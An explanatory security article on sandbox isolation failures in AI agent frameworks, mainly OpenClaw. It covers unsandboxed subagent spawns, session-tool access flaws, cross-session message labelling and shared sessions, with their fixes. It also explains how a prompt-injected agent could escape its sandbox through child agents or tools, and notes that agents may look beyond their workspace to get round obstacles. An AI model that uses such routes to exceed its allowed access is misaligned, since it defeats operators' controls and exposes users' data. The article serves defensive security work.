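# Sandbox isolation failures in AI agent systems: subagents, shared sessions and file paths

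## Agents, sessions and sandboxes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an ordinary program with defined arguments, such as one that writes a file, fetches a web page or executes a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The model only produces text, and the surrounding software, called the runtime, reads tool calls out of that text and executes them.

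The host, the machine that runs the agents and their tools, usually holds data that no single task requires, such as passwords, private documents and other people's conversations. Developers therefore put agents, or at least their tools, in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. A sandbox isolation failure occurs when something inside the sandbox reaches what those limits should have blocked. The problem is much older than AI agents, but agents complicate it because they now start other agents, control web browsers and open files whose names a model supplies, and each of these activities needs its own check.

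### OpenClaw

Many of the documented failures come from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. It first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and took its present name on 29 January, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026). Its central process, the gateway, authenticates callers and routes messages and tool calls. A separate component runs the loop in which the model calls tools. OpenClaw divides its work into sessions. Each session is one continuing run of an agent with its own conversation history, and a session key identifies it. OpenClaw can sandbox tools in a container made by Docker, a widely used program for isolating processes, but its *Sandboxing* page lists this setting as off by default.

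A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a known software flaw in a public register. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, with scores from 7.0 counted as high and from 9.0 as critical. Pirch and colleagues report over 100 CVEs for OpenClaw since its release, 5 critical and 41 high. Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 security advisories (published notices of a flaw) for the project by mid-April 2026, which suggests many of its flaws never got a CVE number.

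### One request, step by step

Suppose a user sends such an agent the message "find the opening hours of Lisbon's museums and save them in a file".

The message arrives through a chat channel. The channel's adapter checks whether the sender is on the list of permitted senders, works out the session key and hands the message to the gateway. OpenClaw's *Security* page explains that on most channels a stranger gets a pairing code and the agent never processes the message. The runtime then assembles the model's input: the system prompt (standing instructions), relevant notes from the agent's memory, descriptions of the available tools, the session's history and the new message. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the runtime executes the tool, appends the output to the same list of messages and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the loop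 reaches a step limit.

In this example, the model delegates the web research with a tool call that starts a subagent, an agent started by another agent (its parent) to do part of a task. In OpenClaw, a subagent runs in the background in its own session, with its own key. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* page lists "session separation, optional sandboxing" as the means of isolating it. The subagent starts with an empty transcript unless the parent asks OpenClaw to copy the parent's conversation into it. By default, the subagent also lacks the tools for accessing other sessions and for sending messages.

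The child uses the browser tool to open the museums' pages, and the text of each page is added to its list of messages. It then writes the table with the file tool, which interprets the file name relative to the workspace, the directory where the agent is allowed to work. When the child finishes, the runtime passes its result to the parent's session, the parent's model writes an answer, and the gateway delivers that answer to the user.

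### Four boundaries on that path

The boundary between agent and host determines what a command run by the agent or its child can access. In OpenClaw, a sandboxed command runs inside a container, while an unsandboxed one, according to Suwansathit and colleagues, runs directly in the host's shell with full access to files and processes. By default, the container has no network connection and can access only its own workspace, though an operator can give it read-only or read-write access to the agent's real workspace.

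To test how much difference a sandbox makes, Pirch and colleagues ran five attacks across this boundary, including overwriting the agent's own code and harvesting credentials, against four agents in their recommended configurations. All five worked against OpenClaw, which had no sandbox switched on. None worked against Nanobot, a deliberately small agent whose sandbox the researchers had enabled. One worked against IronClaw, a security-minded reimplementation of OpenClaw, and one against NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries, so the results show whether an attack can succeed but give little indication of how often it would.

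A sandboxed agent may start a subagent that is not sandboxed. OpenClaw's operators can configure sandboxing separately for each agent and allow a parent to start a child under a different agent's name. The child's own settings then determine its confinement, unless the software compares them with the parent's. Sandbox inheritance is the rule that the software must make this comparison and keep a subagent at least as confined as its parent. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* documentation describes a guard of this kind, which stops a sandboxed session from starting a child that would run unsandboxed. Such a guard protects only the routes on which the code calls it, and there can be several, since OpenClaw can start both children of its own type and outside coding agents such as Codex or Claude Code.

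Sessions need to be isolated from one another even when all of them are sandboxed. OpenClaw by default creates one container per agent, so two sessions of the same agent share a container and its files. Holding a session key proves nothing about the caller, because OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the key as a routing selector, not an authorisation token. According to the same document, an unsandboxed agent with tools can by default list, read, search and message every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. A sandboxed session can see only its parent and child sessions, but unsandboxed agents can still read its contents.

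The developers do not regard this as a flaw. They designed each gateway to serve one person or a team whose members trust each other, and they say people who don't trust each other should run separate gateways. Pirch and colleagues assumed that an attacker might be one of several people in contact with the same agent, and they extracted another user's session data from all four systems they tested. The researchers and the developers agree on the facts but disagree about how far the defaults should protect a user who hasn't read the documentation. Pirch and colleagues argue that a system should be secure without expert configuration, which seems right for software this popular. Still, for any report of cross-session leakage (the disclosure of one session's data to another session not entitled to it), it is worth asking whether the developers had promised a boundary at that point.

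The last boundary separates the permitted directory from the rest of the disk. OpenClaw doesn't fully enforce this boundary when it runs without a sandbox. Its *Agent workspace* page describes the workspace as a default working directory, "not a hard sandbox". Tools look up relative paths inside the workspace, but an absolute path, which starts from the root of the disk, can lead elsewhere on the host.

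Software meant to stay within one directory has to check every path, which is difficult because the text of a path doesn't always show where it leads. A path may contain components that step up into a parent directory. It may also pass through a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another path, which can sit inside the permitted directory and point outside it. A flaw that lets a supplied path lead outside the permitted directory is called a path traversal. The usual fix is to resolve the path fully before comparing it with the permitted directory. Anthropic documents a check of this kind for the folders that users may attach to its agent.

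*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject differently, sorting the research literature by five boundaries: user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, agent and agent, and system and environment. Much of this scheme concerns the point at which text gains authority it should not have, while the four boundaries above concern what a process can reach once that has happened. An attack that uses a hostile web page to steal a file would cross a boundary of each kind.

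### Tools with more authority than the agent

A sandbox around an agent does little good if the agent can get something outside it to act on the agent's behalf, and tools often run outside. OpenClaw's gateway stays on the host whatever the sandbox setting. Its operator can let chosen tools run commands outside the container, and another setting lets sandboxed sessions control the host's browser. IronClaw confines tools that the runtime calls directly, but not calls made through a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. There are decent reasons for such arrangements. For instance, the browser where the user is already logged in to websites is on the host, and an agent that cannot use it can do much less.

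The result is a tool that holds the host's authority but takes its arguments from a confined agent. A program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of a caller who lacks that authority is called a confused deputy. The tool doesn't check whether the caller is allowed to do what it requests. Nobody has broken into the tool, and the sandbox itself may be working as designed. In the museum example, the child's file tool might be unable to open anything on the host's disk, but a browser tool running on the host could show the child the same files if it accepted any kind of address without checking.

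OpenClaw has had a flaw of this type in the tool that lets an agent change the gateway's own configuration. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, traces the flaw to a list of protected settings that the developers maintained by hand and that fell behind as they added settings to the program. A manipulated model with access to the tool could then make lasting changes to unlisted settings, including some that affected command execution and credential forwarding. The model had no authority of its own over these settings and relied on the tool's, which the guard failed to restrict. In their security guidance, OpenClaw's developers describe the reverse arrangement, where the tool lets the agent change a short list of settings and refuses all others, so new settings are protected by default.

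### Why an agent makes a harmful request

None of this requires a malicious user. One common cause is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in material it reads. For example, one of the museum pages could contain a sentence telling any AI agent that reads it to look up the user's saved passwords. OpenClaw's developers point out that this can happen even when only the owner can message the agent, because the hostile text can arrive in a search result, an email or an attached document.

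The weakness comes from how the runtime builds the model's input. It puts the system prompt, the user's message and the contents of the web page in one list of messages, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are data to process. Pirch and colleagues compare this with computers that keep programs and data in the same memory, where an attacker can supply data that the machine then executes. Computer engineers reduced that problem by marking areas of memory as not executable. Language models have no widely adopted counterpart, and the researchers conclude that defences against prompt injection are "not a robust enforcement boundary".

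Plain error is another cause. A model can get a path wrong or misread a tool's output, and the mistake may persist and influence later work when the runtime condenses old conversation into long-term memory. An agent can also overstep simply by pursuing its task. If it can't find a file it needs in the workspace, it may well look elsewhere on the disk, because people want agents largely to work around obstacles. Whatever the cause, the boundary holds only if some code refuses requests that cross it.

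Telling an agent in its system prompt never to read files outside the workspace makes such reads less likely. But only the model applies that instruction, so later text in the conversation can override it, as Pirch and colleagues note about the security guidance in agents' instruction files. OpenClaw's developers call these guardrails "soft guidance only" and rely on rules about which tools an agent may use, command approvals, the sandbox and lists of permitted senders for hard enforcement. A file tool that checks the resolved path enforces the limit regardless of what the model writes, provided the check is implemented correctly.

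Even a model that refuses 99 requests in 100 is a weak substitute for a permission check, because an attacker can keep trying and an agent that runs all day makes many requests. OpenClaw's developers advise users to run the strongest current model for any agent with tools. Pirch and colleagues ran most of their tests with Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model, then repeated all the IronClaw scenarios with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5. Most attacks still worked, a few only after rewording. One, the extraction of another user's session data, failed on GPT-5.5 within the researchers' budget, and later models may well refuse more.

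## Subagents started outside their parent's sandbox

Before version 2026.3.1, published on 2 March 2026, OpenClaw did not compare a subagent's confinement with its parent's. A sandboxed session could therefore start a subagent that ran directly on the host. This flaw is CVE-2026-32048, and the core of the fix is about fifteen lines of code.

An OpenClaw agent starts a subagent by calling a tool named `sessions_spawn`. The call contains the task as ordinary text and may include another agent's ID, in which case the subagent gets that agent's settings. Operators use a list called `allowAgents` to control which IDs an agent can use. By default, an agent can start subagents only under its own ID.

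### A sandboxed parent and an agent named "research"

The repair, OpenClaw's *fix(security): enforce sandbox inheritance for sessions_spawn*, includes a test that recreates the situation with two agents. The agent "main" uses the default sandbox mode, "all", which puts every session in a sandbox, while the agent "research" overrides the default with "off". The `allowAgents` list for "main" includes "research", and a session of "main" requests a "research" child.

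In the older versions, such a request went through as follows:

1. The spawn code looked for "research" in the list of agents that "main" may use, and found it.
2. It created a session key for the child, made up of the name "research", the word "subagent" and a random identifier.
3. When the child needed to run something, OpenClaw worked out from that key which agent the session belonged to and read that agent's sandbox mode.
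4. The mode was "off", so the child ran on the host.

Only the settings of "research" determined whether the child was sandboxed, and no code checked whether the session making the request was sandboxed. The operator had allowed "main" to use "research" and had chosen not to sandbox "research", which is reasonable for an agent that only the operator starts. Both settings worked as documented, but neither covered the case of a sandboxed session starting an unsandboxed agent.

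The combination matters because the parent writes the child's task and receives its result. Suppose a hostile web page has taken over "main" through prompt injection. The sandbox keeps "main" from opening the host's files, but a child under "research" can open them, and "main" can ask that child to return their contents.

The repaired code looks up the sandbox status of both sessions right after creating the child's key. If the requester is sandboxed and the child would not be, the code returns the status "forbidden", with a message suggesting a sandboxed target or the requester's own agent. The test also confirms that the code returns before calling the gateway, so no child exists even briefly.

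Most installations were probably never exposed. GitHub's *OpenClaw's sandboxed sessions_spawn now enforces sandbox inheritance for cross-agent spawns* (2026) limits the impact to "mixed-agent setups that allow cross-agent spawning". The flaw affected only operators who had turned on OpenClaw's sandbox, which is off by default, for one agent, left another agent outside it, and allowed the first to start the second. GitHub rates the flaw as moderate, but VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.1* gives it a score of 7.7, which counts as high.

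### Coding agents started through ACP

The same tool can also start a child through ACP, the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for communication between code editors and coding agents. Its developers say that without a standard, every editor needs a custom integration for every agent. An editor that supports ACP can start any compatible agent on the same machine as a subprocess and exchange structured messages with it. The company Zed introduced the protocol in August 2025, according to a blog post by Marc Nuri, who warns that other protocols have used the same acronym. OpenClaw acts as the editor, and *ACP agents*, in its documentation, lists Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI among the coding agents it can run this way.

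ACP agents run on the host, and they are unsandboxed in every configuration, even when their parent is sandboxed. According to OpenClaw's *ACP agents delivery model*, the sandbox policy does not cover them, and a coding agent can read and write whatever its own permission settings and working directory allow. OpenClaw still checks whether the operator has enabled ACP and permitted the requested agent.

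The fix in 2026.3.1 covered only ordinary subagents. Calls to `sessions_spawn` that specify ACP as the runtime go through a different function, which had no equivalent check. GitHub's *OpenClaw* advisory (2026) on the missing ACP check, GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3, appeared on 3 March, one day after the first advisory. It lists all versions up to and including 2026.3.1 as affected and 2026.3.2 as the fixed version.

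Because ACP children always run on the host, the new check refuses every ACP spawn from a sandboxed session without determining the child's status. It treats the requester as sandboxed if either the configuration or a flag passed with the call indicates a sandbox, so a sandboxed session is still blocked if one of them is wrong.

The repair also closed a related gap. A caller can set the `sandbox` argument to "require" to insist on a sandboxed child. The older code did not pass this argument to the ACP function, so a caller who required a sandbox apparently got a child running on the host, with no error message. Version 2026.3.2 rejects ACP requests that set `sandbox` to "require".

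OpenClaw's developers also had to change the system prompt. If ACP was enabled, a sandboxed agent's prompt had included an instruction to start an ACP session for requests like "do this in codex", even though it also included the statement "Sub-agents stay sandboxed" a few lines later. An agent could therefore leave its sandbox by following its instructions in response to an ordinary request, with no attacker involved. The developers removed the instruction from sandboxed agents' prompts and added a notice that OpenClaw blocks ACP spawns.

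Even then, a user in a sandboxed chat could still start an ACP session on the host by typing the command `/acp spawn`. The code behind this command initialised the session directly, without the check that the tool now had. GitHub's *OpenClaw* advisory (2026) on the command, CVE-2026-27646, is dated 8 March and lists 2026.3.7 as the fixed version. The flaw is less alarming because only authorised users could exploit it.

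This time the developers put the check in a shared function and called it on both routes, which is better than keeping two copies that can become inconsistent. But anyone who adds another route must remember to call the function. Putting the check in the code that initialises ACP sessions would probably be more reliable, because every route has to pass through that code, including any added later.

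### Limits on depth and number of children

Confinement also includes limits on how deeply subagents can be nested and how many a session can have active at once. OpenClaw counts the main session as depth 0, its children as depth 1, and so on. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, sessions can by default start children down to depth 5, and each session can have five active children. In the earlier version 2026.2.17, the default depth limit was 1, so only the main agent could start subagents.

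With five children per session and five levels, a single main session could have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 descendants. A separate cap lets only eight run at a time by default. The limits are mainly meant to stop a confused or manipulated agent from endlessly starting children that each cost money and can act on their own.

A depth limit works only if each new session records how many generations are above it. In OpenClaw versions up to 2026.4.21, a restricted subagent that started an ACP session could fail to pass on this count. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw's ACP child sessions inherit subagent security envelope constraints* (2026), the child session could also lose the cap on the number of children, the restrictions on which agents it may start, and the control scope, which governs the other sessions a subagent may manage. A child without a depth count can be mistaken for the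 first session in a new chain, and if its descendants start sessions the same way, the chain may never reach the limit.

Version 2026.4.22 fixes this flaw, CVE-2026-44997, by working out the child's limits at spawn time and storing them with the child's session. It then enforces the caps on depth and active children on the ACP route too.

Sandboxed sessions had been unable to start ACP children since March, so the affected subagents presumably ran on the host under other restrictions. Losing the limits did not in itself give them new access to files or networks, and OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.22* (2026) rates the severity at only 2.3. As in March, though, the developers had built a restriction for ordinary subagents, but the ACP route created children without it.

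### The rule stated formally

Let P(s) be the set of permissions that a session s has. Each permission is an action on a resource, such as reading a certain file, connecting to a certain address, or starting a child under a certain agent. Sandbox inheritance is the requirement that

P(child) ⊆ P(parent)

for every resource, and on every route by which a parent can create a child. The symbol ⊆ means that every permission in the first set is also in the second. The child may have fewer permissions than the parent, or the same ones, but none that the parent lacks.

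If every child's permissions lie within its parent's, then a grandchild's permissions also lie within the original parent's. The software therefore only has to compare two sessions at each spawn. But if any route for starting a subagent skips this check, the guarantee no longer covers a child started that way or any of its descendants.

Without the rule, a parent can bring about more than its own permissions list shows. The parent writes the child's task and reads the result, so it can in effect use P(parent) ∪ P(child), everything that either may do. Confining the parent more tightly therefore doesn't help.

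Take the agent that collects museum opening hours. Suppose it may read and write in its workspace, reach the museums' websites, and start children under "research". Four possible children compare with it like this:

| Session | Files | Network | May start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Read and write in the workspace | Museum websites | "research" | |
| Child A | Read in the workspace | Museum websites | Nothing | Allowed |
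| Child B | None | Any website | Nothing | Refused: network |
| Child C | Read the whole disk | None | Nothing | Refused: files |
| Child D | Read in the workspace | None | "admin" | Refused: spawning |

Child B can't open any files, but the parent can copy a file's contents into B's task, and B can send them to any website. The comparison has to succeed separately for each resource, because less access to one doesn't offset more access to another.

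Child D has modest access, and its only excess is the right to start "admin". If every later spawn obeyed the rule, a child under "admin" could get no more than D has, and this excess would do little harm. But OpenClaw's history is a good reason not to count on that. Refusing to start D makes a gap in some other route matter less.

Copying a numerical limit from parent to child is not always enough. A parent allowed two more generations of subagents must allow its child only one, or nesting has no limit. Similarly, if every session may have five active children, the total can still grow with each generation without any session exceeding its limit. Only a cap shared by a parent and all its descendants, like OpenClaw's limit of eight concurrent runs, bounds the total.

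Software can prevent a subagent from having more permissions than its parent in two ways. It can compare the target agent's settings with the parent's permissions and refuse the spawn if the target has any permission the parent lacks, as OpenClaw does. It can also start the child with only the permissions that both have. The second approach produces fewer refusals, but the child may fail halfway through its task because it lacks a permission that its own configuration appeared to grant. An immediate refusal at least makes the mismatch visible to whoever set up the agents.

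### What OpenClaw's guard compares

The guard from 2026.3.1 is much coarser than the formal rule because it compares only whether each session is sandboxed. If all four children in the table ran in containers, this check alone would accept them all, since an operator can give a container broad network access or a view of the whole disk. OpenClaw's other restrictions, including an inherited tool policy, may block some of these cases. The check does rule out the largest difference, where the parent runs in a container and the child runs on the bare host.

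The comparison leaves out credentials. According to OpenClaw's documentation on nested subagents, a child gets the credentials of the agent under whose name it runs, plus a shared set as a fallback. A sandboxed child under "research" may therefore have a login that its sandboxed parent under "main" doesn't. This violates the formal rule, but whether it is a flaw depends on what the operator expects.

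Information about the host can also leak to subagents. GitLab's July 2026 advisory, *Sandboxed session spawn could expose the real workspace path to child prompts*, describes how the prompt given to a sandboxed parent's child could include the workspace's location on the host. The leak is small, since knowing a path gives no access to it, and it is easy to overlook if one thinks of permissions only as lists of files and addresses.

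The formal rule also leaves open whether the subset requirement applies only when the child is spawned or for as long as it runs. OpenClaw mixes the two. A child keeps a copy of the tool rules that applied to the person whose message led to the spawn, and a background run continues to use that copy even if the operator later changes that person's rules. Changes to the sandbox settings and the depth limit, however, also affect existing children. The difference hardly matters for a child that finishes in a minute, but one that runs all day could keep a withdrawn permission for hours.

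### When a confined agent needs more access

Some designs require what the rule forbids. An operator might confine an agent that reads incoming email, because strangers can write to it, and still want it to add appointments to a calendar that only a more privileged agent can reach. One could read the configuration in OpenClaw's test this way, because the operator had explicitly put "research" on the list, a choice the repair overrides.

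I think the developers were nevertheless right to refuse by default.

An operator who lists an agent in `allowAgents` may not have considered the sandbox. Wrongly allowing a subagent to start outside the sandbox exposes the host, which is worse than the error message caused by wrongly refusing it.

A sandboxed agent can still add calendar events by sending a date, a time and a title to a small program outside the sandbox. The program can only add events. It checks that the date is valid and the title is short, writes to one fixed calendar, and reports success or failure. Unix systems have long let users change their passwords in this way. An ordinary user cannot edit the password file, but can run a program that can edit it and that changes only that user's own entry.

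Under the formal rule, the confined agent has one more permission, "request a calendar event", which the operator granted deliberately. The subset requirement does not apply because the agent has started no child. An attacker who takes over the agent can fill the calendar with nonsense but cannot read the disk. If the agent had an unconfined child, the same attacker could do anything the child's tools allow.

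A developer fixes the range of actions a request can trigger in advance, in code, whereas a model chooses the child's actions at run time, based on text that the confined agent wrote. An operation that accepts any shell command is therefore effectively an unconfined child. So is a privileged agent that receives requests as free text and relies on its own model to refuse the bad ones, since this recreates the confused deputy problem with a language model as the deputy.

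It helps if the software has separate tools for copying the parent agent and for delegating to an agent with different settings. ZeroClaw Labs' *SubAgents*, the documentation of another agent project, describes one tool that runs the same agent again with the parent's permissions, minus any the parent removes. A separate tool handles delegation, and the developers warn that the two are not interchangeable. In OpenClaw, one optional argument to `sessions_spawn` determines whether it starts a copy of the parent or an agent with entirely different settings. In OpenClaw's *docs(security): document sessions_spawn sandbox=require hardening*, the developers advise operators to deny the tool unless they need it and to list only agents whose sandbox settings they trust.

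Narrow requests require someone to foresee each need and write an operation for it, but people use agents largely for tasks that nobody foresaw. For those tasks, OpenClaw relies on the user. It instructs sandboxed agents in their prompt to "ask first" instead of spawning a child when they need access outside the sandbox. This makes some work clumsier. A sandboxed OpenClaw agent cannot hand a programming job to Codex or Claude Code through ACP, so someone has to start that job from an unsandboxed session, at least while ACP sessions run on the host.

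## Subagents that could reach other sessions

A subagent confined to a container can still affect sessions outside it. OpenClaw's session tools work on records that the gateway keeps on the host for every session, so the container does not restrict calls to these tools. OpenClaw therefore needs a separate check on which sessions a caller may read, control or write to. In February and March 2026, its developers fixed three flaws in how it handled these calls.

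### A status tool that accepted any session key

The `session_status` tool shows a session's usage, current model and any linked background task. According to OpenClaw's *Session tools*, it can also set a model override, a stored choice of model that replaces the default for one session. The caller can pass a session key to specify the session.

OpenClaw already restricted which sessions a caller could name. GitHub's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) reports that the tools for listing sessions, reading transcripts and sending messages had given access to more sessions than some operators intended. Version 2026.2.15 therefore introduced a visibility setting with four levels. The level `self` covers only the current session, `tree` adds the subagents it has started, `agent` covers every session of the same agent, and `all` can extend to other agents' sessions. The default was `tree`, and OpenClaw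 limited sandboxed sessions to that level even if the operator chose a wider one. A subagent's tree does not include its parent or siblings.

The three tools named in that advisory did not include `session_status`, which did not apply the rule in versions up to 2026.3.8. GitHub's *GHSA-WCXR-59V9-RXR8* (2026) explains that a sandboxed subagent could supply the key of its parent's or a sibling's session, read that session's data and change its stored model override. This flaw is CVE-2026-32918. Since version 2026.3.11, the tool has checked visibility before reading or changing anything.

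The model override is probably more worrying, because an attacker who took over a subagent through prompt injection could have moved its parent to a weaker model, which might follow injected instructions more readily. The change would have outlasted the subagent, because OpenClaw stores the override with the parent's session.

Even so, the published scores look high. NVD's *CVE-2026-32918* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a score of 9.2 from VulnCheck, which gave only 7.7 to the flaw that let a subagent run directly on the host. To reach 9.2, VulnCheck assumed a serious loss of both confidentiality and integrity, but the documented output of `session_status` is a status summary, not a transcript. CVE-2026-32918 also affected only subagents whose tool policy allowed `session_status`.

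### One parent and two children

The second flaw involved a tool named `subagents`, which let a session list subagent runs, stop them ("kill") or send them new instructions while they worked ("steer"). OpenClaw's *fix(security): restrict leaf subagent control scope* contains a test with a parent session, which is the main session of the agent "main", and two child sessions it has started. One child runs in a sandbox and is a leaf, meaning that it is at the depth limit and cannot start subagents of its own. Its sibling runs unsandboxed.

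Sandbox inheritance permits this arrangement as long as the parent also runs on the host.

In the older code, a subagent that could start children saw its own children when it used the tool. A leaf subagent could not start any, so its list would always have been empty, and the developers wanted it to see its siblings' progress. The code therefore looked up the session that had started the leaf and handled the leaf's request as if that session had made it.

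The lookup was a reasonable convenience for listing running tasks, but steer and kill requests used it too, so the leaf subagent could make those requests with its parent's authority. The only remaining check stopped a session from targeting itself.

| Request | Up to 2026.3.8 | From 2026.3.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent steers or kills either child | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leaf lists runs | Shows its parent's runs | Tool unavailable by default |
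| Leaf steers or kills itself | Refused | Refused |
| Leaf steers or kills its sibling | Allowed | Refused |
| Subagent with a child of its own steers that child | Allowed | Allowed |

The fourth row shows the flaw. GitHub's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) explains that the sibling carried out the leaf's instructions under its own, broader tool policy, so the leaf could get work done on the host without leaving its container. The formal rule still held, since P(leaf) ⊆ P(parent), but it does not cover what a parent's children may later do to each other, so the leaf could in effect use P(leaf) ∪ P(sibling).

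The repair takes the `subagents` tool away from leaves by default. It also treats every subagent's request as coming from that subagent, never from its parent. Finally, the code refuses to steer or kill a run unless the session making the request is the one that started the run. Any one of these changes would have blocked the request in the fourth row, so an operator who gives a leaf the tool back still has the protection of the other two. The advisory describes control as limited to the caller's descendants, but the code is stricter and lets a subagent control only runs it started itself, not runs started by its children.

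GitHub scores this flaw's severity at 8.8. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-32915* scores it at 9.3, mostly because it uses a newer version of the scale. This flaw probably affected more installations than the `session_status` flaw, because the older code deliberately let leaf subagents keep the `subagents` tool "for visibility", and every subagent was a leaf under the old default depth limit of 1.

Callers could still reach the same child subagents by sending them messages. According to GitHub's *GHSA-X2CM-HG9C-MF5W* (2026), the send action did not check whether the caller's control scope allowed this until version 2026.3.22. By June, OpenClaw's documentation described the `subagents` tool as a way to list runs and no longer mentioned steering or killing them, which suggests that the developers had given up on letting models use the tool for control.

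### Finding a session and having a right to it

A session key identifies a session but does not establish whether the caller may access it. That decision also requires the caller's identity and the requested action.

Some systems do give access to anyone who has the right identifier. A link to a shared document, for instance, may contain a long random string, and anyone with the link can open the document. This works only while the identifier stays secret, and OpenClaw's session keys don't stay secret. Miggo's *GHSA-hv93-r4j3-q65f* reproduces an advisory on an earlier flaw in OpenClaw's hooks, the web addresses through which other programs send events to an agent. A caller with a valid hook token could choose which session received its text. Common session keys consisted of the agent's name, a word for the type of conversation and the other person's identifier, so a caller who knew those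 could work out the key.

A subagent's key includes a random part, which makes it hard to guess. But `sessions_spawn` returns the key to the parent, and `sessions_list` returns the keys of all sessions the caller can see, so each key appears in text that a model reads and may repeat. Even if keys stayed secret, using them as permission wouldn't distinguish a caller allowed to read a session from one allowed to stop it.

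OpenClaw's web interface authenticated callers but failed to establish whether they could take a particular action on a particular session. Its gateway has a web address for stopping a session, which includes the session's key. GitHub's *GHSA-9p93-7j67-5pc2* (2026) describes how the gateway treated any request to that address with a valid token as if it came from an administrator, without checking whether the caller owned the session. A later advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-5hff-46vh-rxmw* (2026), describes how callers with read-only permission could still stop a running subagent through the same address until version 2026.4.2.

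Web developers know this type of flaw as an insecure direct object reference. OpenClaw's developers close many reports of it without action, including reports that operators who share a gateway can read sessions on it. The two March flaws were different because the developers had promised that a sandboxed session would stay within its own tree.

### Messages stored as if a user had typed them

An agent is allowed to message another session with the `sessions_send` tool, and it can wait for the reply. The third flaw was in how OpenClaw recorded these messages.

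Each message a model receives has a role, and "user" normally marks what a person typed. Developers train models to give considerable weight to instructions in user messages. OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.12 stored messages from other sessions under the role "user", with no record of where they came from, according to GitHub's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026).

Suppose one agent reads incoming email and another manages the owner's calendar. If a hostile email caused the first agent to tell the second to clear next week's appointments, the calendar agent's transcript would show a request from the owner. The calendar agent's model could not distinguish this from a real request, and neither could other programs that read the transcript, such as the code that picks out facts about the user for long-term memory.

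Since version 2026.2.13, OpenClaw has attached a provenance record to each such message and kept it in the transcript. The record identifies the message as coming from another session. Code that reads transcripts or prepares memories checks the record and no longer treats the text as the user's own words. The runtime also adds a visible label to the message when it assembles the model's input. The message still has the role "user" because OpenClaw has to stay compatible with the model providers' interfaces.

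This fixes the problem for programs, because OpenClaw's own code writes the record and other code can test it with the same result every time. The model receives only the label, as more text in the same list of messages. OpenClaw's documentation says the receiving agent "should treat" a labelled message as data from a tool, not as an instruction from the user, but nothing forces the model to do so. The documentation gives no figures on how often models comply.

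The label identifies the type of sender but not which requests that sender may make, so it isn't obvious what complying would look like. Agents send each other messages to get work done, and a calendar agent that ignored every request from another session would be useless. Code can set those limits, for example by refusing to delete appointments when the current task began with a message from another session. For operators who cannot upgrade, GitHub's advisory similarly recommends that their own code check a message's origin rather than rely on its role, or else that they restrict or disable `sessions_send`.

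A label also covers only the message it is attached to. OpenClaw can let the two agents continue the exchange after the first reply, for up to five turns by default, and it labels those follow-up replies too. But the receiving model may restate a request in its own words or write it into a file, and the label doesn't automatically carry over. Tracing each piece of text in a model's output back to its source is much harder than labeling messages on arrival.

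Labels can also help the person watching. Claude Code added messages between sessions in August 2026. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) explains that the receiving session shows a "Message from" row once Claude has read the message, and the user can expand the row to see the text. The model may already have started to act on the message by then, but the user can find out why. OpenClaw keeps messages between sessions out of some human conversations, because `sessions_send` refuses to deliver to threads in apps such as Slack and Discord.

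### When several people write to one agent

People can also end up in each other's sessions. OpenClaw's *Session management* explains that the gateway chooses a session for each incoming message based on its source. Each group chat and room has its own session, and each scheduled job starts a new one. By default, all direct messages go to the agent's main session, regardless of sender or app.

For a single owner this is convenient, because a conversation can start in one app and continue in another. With several senders, everyone takes part in the same conversation without seeing the others' messages. In an example from an older edition of OpenClaw's documentation, Alice writes to the agent about a medical appointment, and Bob then asks the agent what he and it were talking about. The model may answer Bob from Alice's messages. Nobody has to bypass a check, because the runtime has already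 put those messages into the model's input. OpenClaw normally starts a new session every day at 4 a.m., which limits how far back such an answer is likely to reach, though stored memory can carry information into later sessions.

Operators can separate the senders with the setting `session.dmScope`:

| Value | Who shares a session |
|---|---|
| `main` (default) | Everyone who sends the agent direct messages |
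| `per-peer` | One person's messages across channels |
| `per-channel-peer` | One person's messages on one channel |
| `per-account-channel-peer` | One person's messages on one channel to one of the agent's accounts |

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* recommends `per-channel-peer` when more than one person can write to the agent. If two identities belong to the same person, an operator can link them so that they share a session again. OpenClaw's audit command also recommends separate sessions if it detects direct messages from several people.

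New installations now isolate direct messages less than they used to. According to the older edition of the documentation, the command-line setup wrote `per-channel-peer` into the configuration. The current setup leaves the value unset, so all direct messages go into one session until someone sets it.

Separate sessions keep Alice's messages out of the input for Bob's conversation, but the model may still be able to look them up with a session tool. OpenClaw's default visibility level has changed from `tree` to `all`. The notes for *v2026.9.2* include an instruction for operators with several agents on one gateway to review their settings before upgrading. On an unsandboxed agent with the new default, Bob could ask what Alice wrote, and it would be up to the model to refuse.

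The `agent` level would not help here, because Alice's and Bob's sessions belong to the same agent. An operator who wants to keep them apart needs `tree` or `self` in addition to `per-channel-peer`. A sandbox restricts the session tools in the same way, but it does not separate files in a shared container.

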